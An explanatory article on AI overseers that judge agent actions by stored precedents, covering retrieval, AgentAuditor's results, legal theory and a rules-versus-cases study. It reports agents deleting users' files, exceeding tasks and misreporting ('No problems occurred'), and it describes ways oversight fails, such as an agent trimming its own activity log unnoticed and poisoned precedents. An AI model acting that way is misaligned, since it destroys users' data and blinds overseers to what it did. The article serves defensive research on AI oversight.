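# Automated oversight by precedent and its limits on new kinds of cases

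## What is an overseer that judges by precedent?

An *overseer* is a model or program that decides whether another system's behaviour, or a request to it, is acceptable. An overseer that judges by precedent compares an AI system's proposed action, or a user's request, with similar cases that people have already decided, and allows or blocks it accordingly. An overseer that stands in front of a deployed model and allows or blocks requests or actions is a *guardrail*. Common-law judges have long used a similar method, settling disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts settled similar ones.

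### Why people cannot review every action

The need for automated overseers is clearest with agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent may run hundreds of file operations and commands on a user's machine, with all of the user's own privileges. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described an alleged accident with more than 450 deletions a second, too fast for anyone to step in between one deletion and the next. Inside a large company, there are so many runs that people cannot review every one. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's automated monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, of which about 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts that went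 to people.

Most agents therefore stop and ask permission before a risky step, but users almost always say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the experimenters replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap between human and automated review is probably smaller for a careful engineer guarding a live system. Anthropic still recommends personal review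 for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The same data show that people do look closely at some things. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of single permission requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, so each question about a routine action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long reliance on automation gradually weakens the skills a reviewer needs to notice that something is wrong. More hopefully, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. An overseer that settles the routine cases would leave people freer to intervene in this way.

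### Three ways to automate the review

One way to guide an overseer is to write rules. In the automated check from that experiment, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model reads more than twenty rules about what to block, including irreversible data loss, changes to shared resources and the disabling of logs, along with a list of exceptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Even when a rule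 requires authorisation, someone or something must still decide what a vague instruction authorises.

Written rules can also fail to cover a case. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes a program that checks scenes against explicit safety rules and can cover only what those rules express. When its developers added a search for similar past cases, results improved in all four domains they tried, most in advertising (2.4 points) and construction (2.1 points), where compliance more often depends on context. The gains were modest, and each rule in the test had six stored cases of its own, so the results concern rules for which the developers had already collected examples.

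A second way is to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Developers collect thousands of labelled examples, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier is not given the written policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so it has to infer the policy from what the examples in each category have in common. OpenAI was releasing models that do read a policy, but it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, and at lower cost per decision. The drawback is that developers must retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

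The remaining way, and the subject here, is to keep the decided cases and consult them for each new one. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an image guardrail that works this way. Each entry in its database holds an image, a caption, the policy at issue, a label saying whether the image violates that policy, and a rationale. The people who set the policy supply the labels, and a model writes the captions and rationales. For a new image, the guardrail finds the most similar entry and gives its policy and rationale to the model that decides. The guardrail's owner can change its behaviour by adding entries, without retraining anything.

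Developers can combine these methods. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed collections of judged cases to complement the high-level principles that AI companies write for their models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, study systems that show a language model past decisions alongside a written policy. In one of their cases, a customer wants a refund for a video game after three hours of play. The policy guarantees refunds only below two hours and leaves everything else to discretion, where a record of earlier decisions might help.

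### Cases, similarity and shift

A *precedent* is a past case stored with its facts, the decision made on it, and sometimes the reason for that decision. The *store* is the collection of precedents that an overseer can consult, and the *target case* is the new case that it must judge.

Computer scientists studied this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a new patient reminds a physician of someone treated two weeks earlier. The physician retrieves that case because the important symptoms match, reuses its diagnosis and treatment, revises them if they turn out not to work, and retains the outcome for future patients. Law was among the field's first applications. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning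 and law*, trace the work to the early 1980s and to HYPO, a program for trade secret disputes and the first legal system of this type to use actual precedents. HYPO picked out the best cases for each side and generated an argument, a reply and a rebuttal, but did not give a verdict. Rissland et al. also noted that *stare decisis*, the courts' standard that similar cases should receive similar decisions, does not specify how to determine similarity.

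Modern systems usually fill that gap with arithmetic. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, which a trained model computes in such a way that items with similar content get similar lists. *Retrieval* is the search for the stored precedents most similar to the target case. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

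The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication* (2026) uses this score to settle disputes over taxi orders. The system embeds the text of the disputed order, retrieves the past orders with the highest scores, and has a language model summarize the pattern in those decisions in a short note.

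A high score means that two descriptions are alike, but they can match in nearly every word and still differ in the one fact that should decide the case. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model approved deletions during a clean-up of old files. It correctly deleted a file that had been under legal hold (an order to preserve evidence), because the legal department had lifted the hold. Four files later, it deleted another file whose hold was still in force. The model was following its own earlier decision in the same session, not one retrieved from a separate store, but a search by embedding could lead to the same mistake.

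*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases from which an overseer's store was drawn and the cases the overseer now meets. It can come from new users, a new tool, or a more capable agent that finds new ways of doing a task. A test can easily miss it. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues took both the stored images and the test images from one public dataset, so the new cases resembled the old ones by design. The ride-hailing system is stricter in one respect, since it retrieves only orders that the company processed before the one in dispute. In July 2026, after pausing internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI argued that a safety evaluation is most useful when it reflects the distribution of real deployment.

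### An example: the file agent

Suppose that an overseer watches an agent that manages files for the staff of an office. Before each action, the overseer allows or blocks it. People have described the stored cases by their *factors*, features that count for one outcome or the other. Three factors favour blocking:

- B1: the action is irreversible.
- B2: it touches other people's data.
- B3: it lies outside the task.

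Three favour allowing:

- A1: the user authorised it.
- A2: a backup exists.
- A3: the agent disclosed it.

B1 means that the agent has no command that would reverse the action. B1 and A2 can therefore both apply, as when the agent permanently deletes a file but a copy survives on another drive.

The factors in this imaginary office correspond to harm that real agents have done. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In a case from November 2026, an agent asked to renumber pages went outside its task and accidentally deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture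 notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

The store starts with one precedent. A user told the agent to empty a shared folder, and the agent proposed to permanently delete everything in it, including colleagues' documents. There was no backup, and the agent had not said whose documents they were. The case has B1, B2 and A1. A reviewer blocked the deletion, citing B1. Three target cases now arrive.

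| Case | What the agent proposes | For blocking | For allowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Permanently delete a shared folder, as the user asked | B1, B2 | A1 | Block, because of B1 |
| Easy | Permanently delete a colleague's folder while renaming photos | B1, B2, B3 | none | Block |
| Arguable | Permanently delete a shared folder, as the user asked, with a backup in place | B1, B2 | A1, A2 | Open |
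| Novel | Shorten every text file in a folder, including the agent's own activity log | none | A1, A2 | Open |

In the easy case, everything that counted against the first deletion also counts against the new one. The action also lies outside the task, and this time nobody has authorised it. If the user's permission was not enough to justify the first deletion, a deletion without permission is even harder to justify. Lawyers call this an argument *a fortiori*, and it needs only one precedent.

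The arguable case differs from the precedent only in that a backup exists. The reviewer blocked the first deletion because it was irreversible, and this one is also irreversible, which is a reason to block it too. But a backup removes much of what makes an irreversible deletion bad. Refusing to follow a precedent because of a difference that matters is called *distinguishing* it, and researchers in AI and law have worked out formal rules for when a decision-maker may do so. Sensible people could decide this case either way. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Whoever decides the backup case will have to make a choice as well as consult the record, and the decision will influence later ones once it enters the store.

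In the novel case, the user has asked the agent to shorten every text file in a folder. The files belong to the user, a backup exists, and the agent can reverse its edits. One of the files is the log in which the agent records its own actions. No blocking factor applies and two allowing factors do, so an overseer that only weighed factors would allow the edit. Most people would want to check the edit first, because the log is how they find out what the agent did. Neither the six factors nor the precedent about the shared folder covers that concern.

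Retrieval offers no sure protection, because some stored case is always the nearest, even if it has little to do with the target. A system can require a minimum similarity before it relies on a match; *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a guardrail that uses such a threshold when looking up past cases. But in a larger store, the request to shorten some text files would closely resemble many harmless edits and could easily pass the threshold. Anthropic's written rules mention disabling logs because someone there anticipated the danger. The office's store won't cover it until a person notices the problem, decides the case and adds it.

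Anyone who plans to rely on such an overseer therefore needs to find out what it does with cases unlike those in its store, especially when they look ordinary. They also need to find out how people should maintain the store, including which cases should go in first, who should decide them, and what should happen to a precedent that proves to be wrong or out of date.

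## How does such an overseer reach a verdict, step by step?

An overseer that judges by precedent must put each case into a searchable form, find stored cases that resemble the new one, and work out what they imply. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with one language model and a small embedding model. The system reads a record of what an agent did, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and their results, and labels it safe or unsafe. Its developers use it to grade finished test runs, but a guardrail could apply the same steps to a proposed action.

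### Building the store

AgentAuditor starts from a collection of records. For each one, the language model writes three short descriptions: the scenario (such as "Code Generation"), the type of risk ("Privacy Leak") and the agent's behaviour ("Executed unsafe command"). The first two may each have at most three words, and the last must have fewer than ten. The model chooses its own words, and writes "None Applicable" if it finds no risk. The embedding model then turns the full record and each description into an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers.

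Unlike the factors in the file-agent example, these descriptions contain only a case's topic. "Data Loss" applies equally to a deletion that people blocked and one they allowed because a backup existed.

Next, the program picks out a few typical records. It joins each record's four embeddings into one long list, giving some more weight than others, and compresses the list. A clustering algorithm called FINCH links each record to its nearest neighbour, and records connected by these links form a group. FINCH then treats the average of each group as a single point and repeats the linking, so each round gives fewer, larger groups. AgentAuditor uses the round in which the number of groups is closest to a tenth of the number of records, and keeps the record nearest the centre of each group. Because the number of groups falls in jumps, the share of records kept can be well below a tenth. AgentAuditor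 kept 24 of 564 records (4%) from R-Judge, an earlier test set, and 72 of 1,476 (5%) and 73 of 817 (9%) from two newer sets.

A small store needs few human labels, but choosing its cases this way discards unusual ones. FINCH always joins a record to a neighbour, so it cannot give an unusual case its own group. Luo and colleagues accept this because they expect isolated cases to offer fewer general lessons. That is reasonable for grading typical runs but would be a problem for the office with the file agent. If a reviewer had once blocked an edit to the activity log, FINCH would probably group that case with ordinary text edits and keep an ordinary edit to represent them all.

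Finally, the language model writes the reasoning for each record in the store. It receives the record and the correct label, and explains step by step why the label is right. The prompt forbids questioning the label. An example in the prompt shows how to go through the user's input, the agent's thinking, any outside resources and the agent's response before reaching an overall judgment.

The stored reason is therefore the model's guess at why people decided as they did. In the office's first precedent, the reviewer blocked the deletion of a shared folder because the deletion couldn't be undone. A model that saw only the record and the word "unsafe" might write that the deletion was wrong because the files belonged to colleagues. The difference would matter in a later case where the files were backed up, because a backup largely resolves the reviewer's concern but does less to resolve the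 model's.

### Finding precedents for a new case

When a target case arrives, the language model writes the same three descriptions of it and the embedding model embeds them. Retrieval then takes two rounds. In the first, the program compares the full text of the target with the full text of every stored case, by cosine similarity, and keeps the eight closest. In the second, it scores each of those eight on the descriptions:

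score(j) = w₁ cos(s, sⱼ) + w₂ cos(r, rⱼ) + w₃ cos(b, bⱼ)

Here s, r and b are the embeddings of the target's scenario, risk type and behaviour, and sⱼ, rⱼ and bⱼ are those of stored case j. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which the developers chose by trial, set how much each description counts. From the cases it selected by full text, the program uses the three with the highest scores.

The final prompt contains the three retrieved records, each followed by its stored reasoning, and then the target record with a blank where its reasoning should go. The language model continues the pattern by writing reasoning for the target and ending with a label. It does not take a majority vote of the three precedents, and the template has no instruction about when to follow a precedent and when to distinguish the target from it.

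### The file agent's three cases

Suppose the office has now decided 200 proposed actions and its store holds 20 of them, including the shared-folder precedent. The model might describe the arguable case, the requested deletion with a backup, as "File Management", "Data Loss" and "Deletes shared folder as requested, with backup". The table shows four of the eight cases from the first round, with invented similarities and equal weights of one third.

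| Stored case | Decision | Full text | Scenario | Risk | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a shared folder, as asked, without a backup | Block | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| List the files in a shared folder, as asked | Allow | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Delete the user's own old drafts, with a backup | Allow | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
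| Overwrite a colleague's spreadsheet without asking | Block | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The request to list files ranks second when compared on full text, because it mentions the same folder, but it involves little risk and is removed in the second round. The other three cases go into the prompt. Two support blocking and one supports allowing, so the model still has to decide whether the backup matters as much for colleagues' documents as it did for the user's own drafts.

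In the easy case, the agent would delete a colleague's folder while renaming photos. The overseer should retrieve the shared-folder precedent and perhaps the spreadsheet precedent, both of which support blocking the deletion.

In the novel case, a model that missed the significance of the agent's activity log would describe the action as "Text Editing", "None Applicable" and "Shortens files as requested". The closest stored cases would be harmless edits that were allowed. The full record still includes the log file's name, so a capable model could notice it at the last step, but it would read that record after three examples of similar edits that were fine.

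### How well it works

The main score in these tests is F1:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe records the judge catches, FP the number of safe records it wrongly flags, and FN the number of unsafe records it misses. Slightly more than half of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a judge that flagged every record would score about 69. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 82.3 without a store and 96.3 with AgentAuditor. Its error rate fell from about 19% to 4%, which matches the average error rate of the human experts who labelled a sample of the records.

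Luo and colleagues also built a larger test, ASSEBench, with 2,293 records. They ran three language models on tasks from four existing collections of agent tests, and experts labelled the results. The test has 1,476 records on safety, meaning harm from the agent's own failings, and 817 on security, meaning deliberate attacks. With a store, Gemini's F1 rose from 61.8 to 91.6 on the safety records and from 67.3 to 93.2 on the security records. Human experts did better on the safety records, with 94% accuracy against 91%.

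For borderline safety records, the experts added labels under two standards. Under the strict standard, a record is unsafe if any plausible reading leads to harm. Under the lenient one, it is safe unless it shows clear and direct evidence of significant harm. In one example, a user asks how to get round a filter that blocks links to copyrighted films. The agent refuses to give links but explains how VPNs work, so the record is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. Of the 1,476 records, 835 are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one.

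With a store drawn from each version, Gemini's F1 rose from 62.9 to 92.2 on the strict labels and from 71.2 to 89.6 on the lenient ones. The stored cases conveyed each standard, so the developers did not have to adjust the judge by hand. The same effect may explain much of the gain on the ordinary safety labels. Without a store, Gemini caught 48% of the unsafe records, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all of them but a quarter of its warnings were false. With a store, Gemini caught 91% and 8% of its warnings were false, while Claude caught 94% and 16% of its warnings were false. The precedents seem to have brought two very different models closer to these annotators' standard. That helps an organisation that wants its own standard applied, though it does not mean the models understand danger better.

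In all of these results, the store and the test records came from the same dataset. Luo and colleagues report that they left the stored records out of the scoring. However, they ran the clustering over the whole dataset, so the stored cases were typical of the records the judge would face. An office cannot choose its stored cases this way, because its staff have not yet made the requests the judge will face.

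In a harder test, reported in an appendix, Gemini judged ASSEBench with a store built from R-Judge. Its F1 was 86.4 on the safety records and 84.6 on the security records, which was about 5 and 9 points lower but still far above its scores without a store. Part of the loss may have come from the smaller store, which had 24 cases instead of 72 or 73. However, the two datasets are related, because one of the four collections behind ASSEBench took some of its material from R-Judge. The result is encouraging for a moderate change of source, but it doesn't show what happens with a new kind of case.

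Further experiments with Gemini on R-Judge separate the contributions of the steps.

| What the model saw before the target | F1 |
|---|---|
| No stored cases | 82.3 |
| All 24 stored cases, with reasoning | 76.3 |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 85.1 |
| The three best matches, without reasoning | 83.7 |
| The fourth to sixth best matches, with reasoning | 92.7 |
| The three best matches, with reasoning but without using the descriptions | 94.3 |
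| The three best matches, with reasoning | 96.3 |

Relevant cases without their reasoning helped the model little, as did random cases with reasoning. The model did worse when shown every case than when shown none. The short descriptions added only two points, which suggests that searching the full text was usually enough to find suitable cases.

The choice of cases for the store mattered more. When the experimenters replaced FINCH with k-means, a common clustering method, and kept the same number of cases, F1 fell to 88.1. F1 also fell, to 92.2, when they shortened the embeddings from 512 numbers to 384. They had chosen 512 by comparing scores on R-Judge itself, so the F1 of 96.3 is probably somewhat higher than a fresh test would give.

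A store does not always beat training. AgentAuditor raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 70.2 to 76.7 on R-Judge, but ShieldAgent, the same model trained on 4,000 labelled records, scored 83.7. On ASSEBench's safety records, *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports 91.5 for a trained judge, practically the same as Gemini with a store. AgentAuditor's clearer advantage is that it needed only 24 labelled records for R-Judge. However, the store makes judging slower. QwQ-32B, another open model, took 5.8 hours of processor time to judge R-Judge with the store and 2.7 without. The delay matters little when grading finished runs, but a guardrail would impose it on every action.

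### Reasons from people, and cases from the model

Later systems changed where the reasoning comes from. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge of this kind to study how agents behave in a simulated workplace, for example when a supervisor presses them to skip an approval. The judge looks for three kinds of harm, each with its own store: 241 cases of possible unauthorised disclosure, 238 of possible destructive operations, and 477 in which the agent may have quietly done poor or incomplete work. FINCH selected the cases, but three experts then read each one in full, agreed on a label, and wrote down the evidence and their reason, so no model had to invent a rationale for somebody else's decision.

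Retrieval is simpler than in AgentAuditor. The program embeds the target once and takes the three most similar cases, with no second round. The prompt also contains a written criterion for the harm, so the judge applies a rule and uses precedents to locate the rule's boundary. For destructive operations, the criterion requires a completed action, so an agent that only plans or prepares a deletion counts as safe. This suits an evaluation after the event, but the office would need a different criterion because its overseer has to stop a deletion while it is still a proposal.

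On 200 new records for each harm, half safe and half unsafe, the judge agreed with a separate group of experts on 98.0% for disclosure, 97.5% for destructive operations and 95.0% for poor work. Luo, Mao and colleagues did not test the same judge without its store, so their results don't show how much the precedents contributed. The new records also came from the same benchmark as the stored ones. The experimenters kept the test runs out of the store, but they ran each task under 16 workplace conditions with six models, so the store could still contain other runs of the same task as a test record, with the same files and the same temptation.

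In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) used stored cases to train a model to moderate online posts by analogy, then removed the store. For each training post, a program retrieved similar labelled posts, and a strong reasoning model judged the post by comparing it with them. If it reached the wrong answer, it had to reconsider without being told the right one. A smaller model learned from the resulting explanations. A second round of training taught it to prefer explanations written with retrieved cases in view over those written without them. To judge a new post, the trained model makes up its own comparison cases.

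In one example, a commenter objects to someone needlessly mentioning that a roommate comes from Inner Mongolia. Ordinary retrieval found hostile remarks about people from north-east China, which share the topic but make a very different point. CARO instead produced "Why don't you say it's from Guizhou?", which makes nearly the same objection, and correctly judged the original comment harmless.

On a Chinese dataset with many ambiguous posts, CARO's average F1 was 89.2. The same model scored 64.3 before training and 84.2 after ordinary training on the labels, so analogical reasoning accounts for about five points of the gain. Class-RAG, a moderation system that looks up stored examples, scored 75.5. The training and test posts again came from the same dataset. In a separate English experiment, CARO raised F1 from 78.7 to 87.1 on the dataset that supplied its training posts. The gains on two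 other datasets were smaller, from 70.8 to 74.2 and from 93.3 to 95.0.

Nobody has decided the cases that CARO makes up, so they are not precedents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may generate misleading analogies. A moderator who disagrees with one cannot correct a stored entry and would have to retrain the model. *Membrane* (2026) keeps the store and makes it easier to change by letting a model create, update or delete entries after a decision.

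### Where mistakes go unnoticed

AgentAuditor gives a clear verdict even when earlier steps go wrong. Feature extraction is the first step that can fail silently. A three-word description can easily leave out the fact that should decide the case, and a wrong description looks as tidy as a right one. "None Applicable" is a valid description of the edit to the activity log, and no later step checks it. The descriptions have a small average benefit on R-Judge, but that is little reassurance, because an average over typical records can hide a serious failure on a rare one.

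Retrieval can also fail without any visible sign. AgentAuditor always puts three cases in its prompt, however little they resemble the new one, because it ranks cases by similarity without requiring a minimum. Gemini's score on R-Judge fell 11 points when it was given random cases, yet each verdict would have had the same format and the same kind of explanation. *LiSA* (2026) points out that a badly chosen item makes an answer worse in most systems with a memory, but can directly cause a safety failure in a guardrail.

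At the final judgment, the model may follow a precedent it should have distinguished or disregard one it should have followed, and it can write persuasive reasoning in either case. Experts rated AgentAuditor's explanations as more logical and complete than those of the same models without a store, but a good explanation does not prove that the precedents determined the verdict or that they were right. When the experimenters replaced one of the three retrieved explanations with a misleading one, Gemini's F1 fell from 96.3 to 84.7. Honest labeling mistakes can do similar damage, because the model that writes the stored reasoning has to justify whatever label it is given. F1 was 85.4 when six of the 24 stored cases had wrong labels.

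The office can make such failures easier to trace by saving the descriptions and the retrieved cases with every verdict. If someone later discovers that the agent cut entries from its own log, a reviewer could see that the overseer found no risk in the edit and compared it only with harmless edits.

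## Do past cases guide a judge better than written rules?

The office with the file agent could replace the overseer's store of past cases with a written rule: "Block irreversible actions that affect other people's data." The rule would cover every folder and colleague, including those that no past case involved. But it leaves open whether a deletion is irreversible when a copy survives on another drive. If the office added a sentence about backups, somebody would then have to decide whether a month-old backup counts.

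A store of precedents has a different weakness, which is that a precedent's scope can be unclear. The shared-folder precedent settles one deletion, but it might apply to every shared folder, to any deletion without a backup, or only to folders that contain colleagues' documents.

### What legal theorists disagree about

Philosophers of law have debated this question for decades. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) applies their arguments to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values.

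The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules in ordinary language have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park certainly applies to cars, but it may or may not apply to roller skates. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every situation, and often they have not decided what they would want in the ones they miss. Rules about interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because their words need interpreting too. Hart concluded that judges have to make a fresh choice in doubtful cases, and that these choices fill in the rule's meaning over time.

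Hart also doubted that examples are enough on their own. Suppose a father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy cannot tell from the act alone which parts to copy, such as which hand his father used or how fast he moved. An overseer that has only the facts and outcome of the shared-folder case has the same problem, which is a good reason to store the reviewer's explanation as well.

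The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges need moral values to interpret both rules and cases. His ideal judge first thinks of several principles that might explain the past decisions, and discards any that conflict with most of the important decisions. The judge then chooses the remaining principle that shows the law in its best moral light. Past decisions narrow the choice but don't determine it. Dworkin also thought that a value can stay the same while the practices that serve it change. Piety, for example, leads some people to cover their heads in prayer and others to uncover them. Someone who collected examples of both without knowing their purpose would find only contradictions.

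Caputo compares this theory with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer answers that agree with a list of written principles. Anthropic's researchers once reduced the list to a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model behaved well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. But more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. With only the general principle, the model had to work out what is good for humanity from its training data. Dworkin's judge is hard to predict for a similar reason. Dworkin admitted that in practice judges balance justice against fairness partly by feel.

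The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives priority to past cases over rules. On his account, judges compare a new dispute with earlier ones and rely on narrow principles that explain those results. The practical advantage is that people can accept the same outcome for different reasons, which he calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. One manager in the office might want to block the shared-folder deletion because colleagues own their documents, and another because the company may need the documents in a lawsuit. They could agree on this decision more easily than on a general rule about data.

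Critics object that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs some idea of which similarities matter, and the cases cannot supply it. They add that when a case is least like the precedents, a judge can pick the analogy that gives the preferred result. Sunstein replied that broad principles are even easier to abuse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a forced sterilization law by appealing to the public welfare. In Sunstein's view, the Court failed to test that broad principle against narrower ones that explained the same precedents. He later accepted that judges need some theory to choose between analogies, though he still thinks legal reasoning works mainly by analogy.

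Caputo finds the same difficulty in the case repositories that Feng and colleagues proposed. Experts named features that might change their answer to a case, such as the user's age, and a language model wrote variants of the case in which that feature differed. If people decide differently on two cases that differ only in the user's age, a model can learn that age matters. But the experts have chosen in advance which features to vary, and a repository that varied every feature would have to cover almost every possible case. The office has this problem with its six factors, none of which concerns the agent's activity log.

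Caputo proposes using cases to specify principles more precisely. Members of the public would choose principles, a model would generate borderline cases for each one, and people would decide them. Where supporters of different principles reached the same decision, that decision would become a settled reference for later cases. Caputo says the idea still needs experiments, and he has begun working with the researchers who developed the case-based approach.

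### A direct comparison

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether people and a language model judge more accurately with past cases or with written rules. In the first of two tasks, judges decided whether to keep or remove comments from three communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done.

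In the second task, judges rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of people had seen toxic posts but never been a target, and the other had also been a target. Earlier research had found that these experiences affect how toxic a post seems. The correct answer was the average rating from people in the same group in an older survey, rounded to a whole number.

Chen and Zhang recruited 95 people, 35 through Reddit and 60 through a website for paid survey work. Each person judged ten items, with either rules or cases on the screen. The rules for comments were the community's published guidelines, and for toxicity Chen and Zhang turned the survey's original instructions into a list of rules. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, did the same tasks.

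With cases, the procedure has three steps:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are most similar to the target case.
2. The judge marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The program adopts the most common decision among the marked precedents. If there is a tie, it adopts the tied decision that belongs to the closest case.

Suppose the target is a comment inviting readers to a chat server for a video game, and the judge marks five of the 15 cases as precedents. If moderators removed four of those five comments, the program removes this one too, even if the judge would have kept it. Chen and Zhang call such precedents *binding*. People also made their own final decisions after reviewing the cases, and these decisions show how well they did when the precedents were only examples.

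The table gives the gains in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People, binding precedents | People, own decision | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | Not significant | +23.6 |
| Seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | Not significant | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | Not significant | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | Not significant | +32.9 |
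| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

In four of the five groups, both people and the model did significantly better with binding precedents than with rules. In those same groups, people who read 15 relevant cases and then made the final decision themselves did not do significantly better than people with rules. They seem to have been better at recognising similar past cases than at drawing the conclusion from them. This fits the reasoning behind the design, since Chen and Zhang expected comparing two cases to depend less on personal taste than judging one.

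The samples were small, however. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from ten comments and only just reached significance, with a p-value of 0.045 against the usual limit of 0.05. Chen and Zhang compared binding precedents and examples separately with rules but did not report a test of one against the other, so the advantage of binding precedents over examples is less certain than their advantage over rules.

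The model saw one past case at a time, because 15 cases and their decisions would not fit into a single prompt. It answered only whether that case was relevant, and the program then counted the votes. The large gains for GPT-4 Turbo therefore do not carry over directly to a system such as AgentAuditor, which leaves the verdict to the model. The gains also combine two changes, from rules to cases and from a single verdict to a vote.

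On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. People gained 20 points when they were free to depart from the precedents and almost nothing when the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the community is tolerant. Its moderators tend to leave doubtful comments up, even when they suspect a story is made up, so there may be fewer hard cases in which precedents can improve on the rules. That might explain why binding precedents helped so little, but not why people did so much better when they used the same cases as examples.

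Chen and Zhang also estimated accuracy with fewer retrieved cases. They took the judges' selections from the full 15 and dropped any that a smaller search would have missed, rather than repeating the experiment. Accuracy for two of the groups levelled off at about three to five cases, while accuracy on r/Games was still rising at ten. With only one or three cases, results were erratic, partly because sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right decision. The detailed results show no consistent trend, and differences between neighbouring sizes were not significant, although the paper's abstract describes larger searches as beneficial. A developer would have to find a suitable number of cases separately for each store.

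Adding cases did less harm in Chen and Zhang's study than in AgentAuditor, probably because their judges could reject irrelevant cases one by one before the vote.

### How far the result reaches

The comparison was probably somewhat unfair to rules. Both toxicity groups received the same list of rules even though their ratings differed, while the stored cases carried each group's own ratings. A judge could not learn from the shared list how either group distinguishes a 3 from a 4. Reddit's guidelines are also incomplete, because moderators enforce customs that nobody has written down. The experiment therefore compares past decisions with the rules that happened to exist, and a community that wrote down its customs carefully might narrow the gap. But an organisation that has records of its decisions and only a short policy faces a choice close to the one the experiment tested.

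The correct answers also came from the same moderators or the same survey as the precedents, so a high score means a judge reproduced past practice. If moderators had treated some users unfairly, a judge who copied them would have scored well.

Chen and Zhang randomly drew 10% of each dataset as precedents and another 10% as test cases. Because both came from the same data, the experiment did not test distribution shift.

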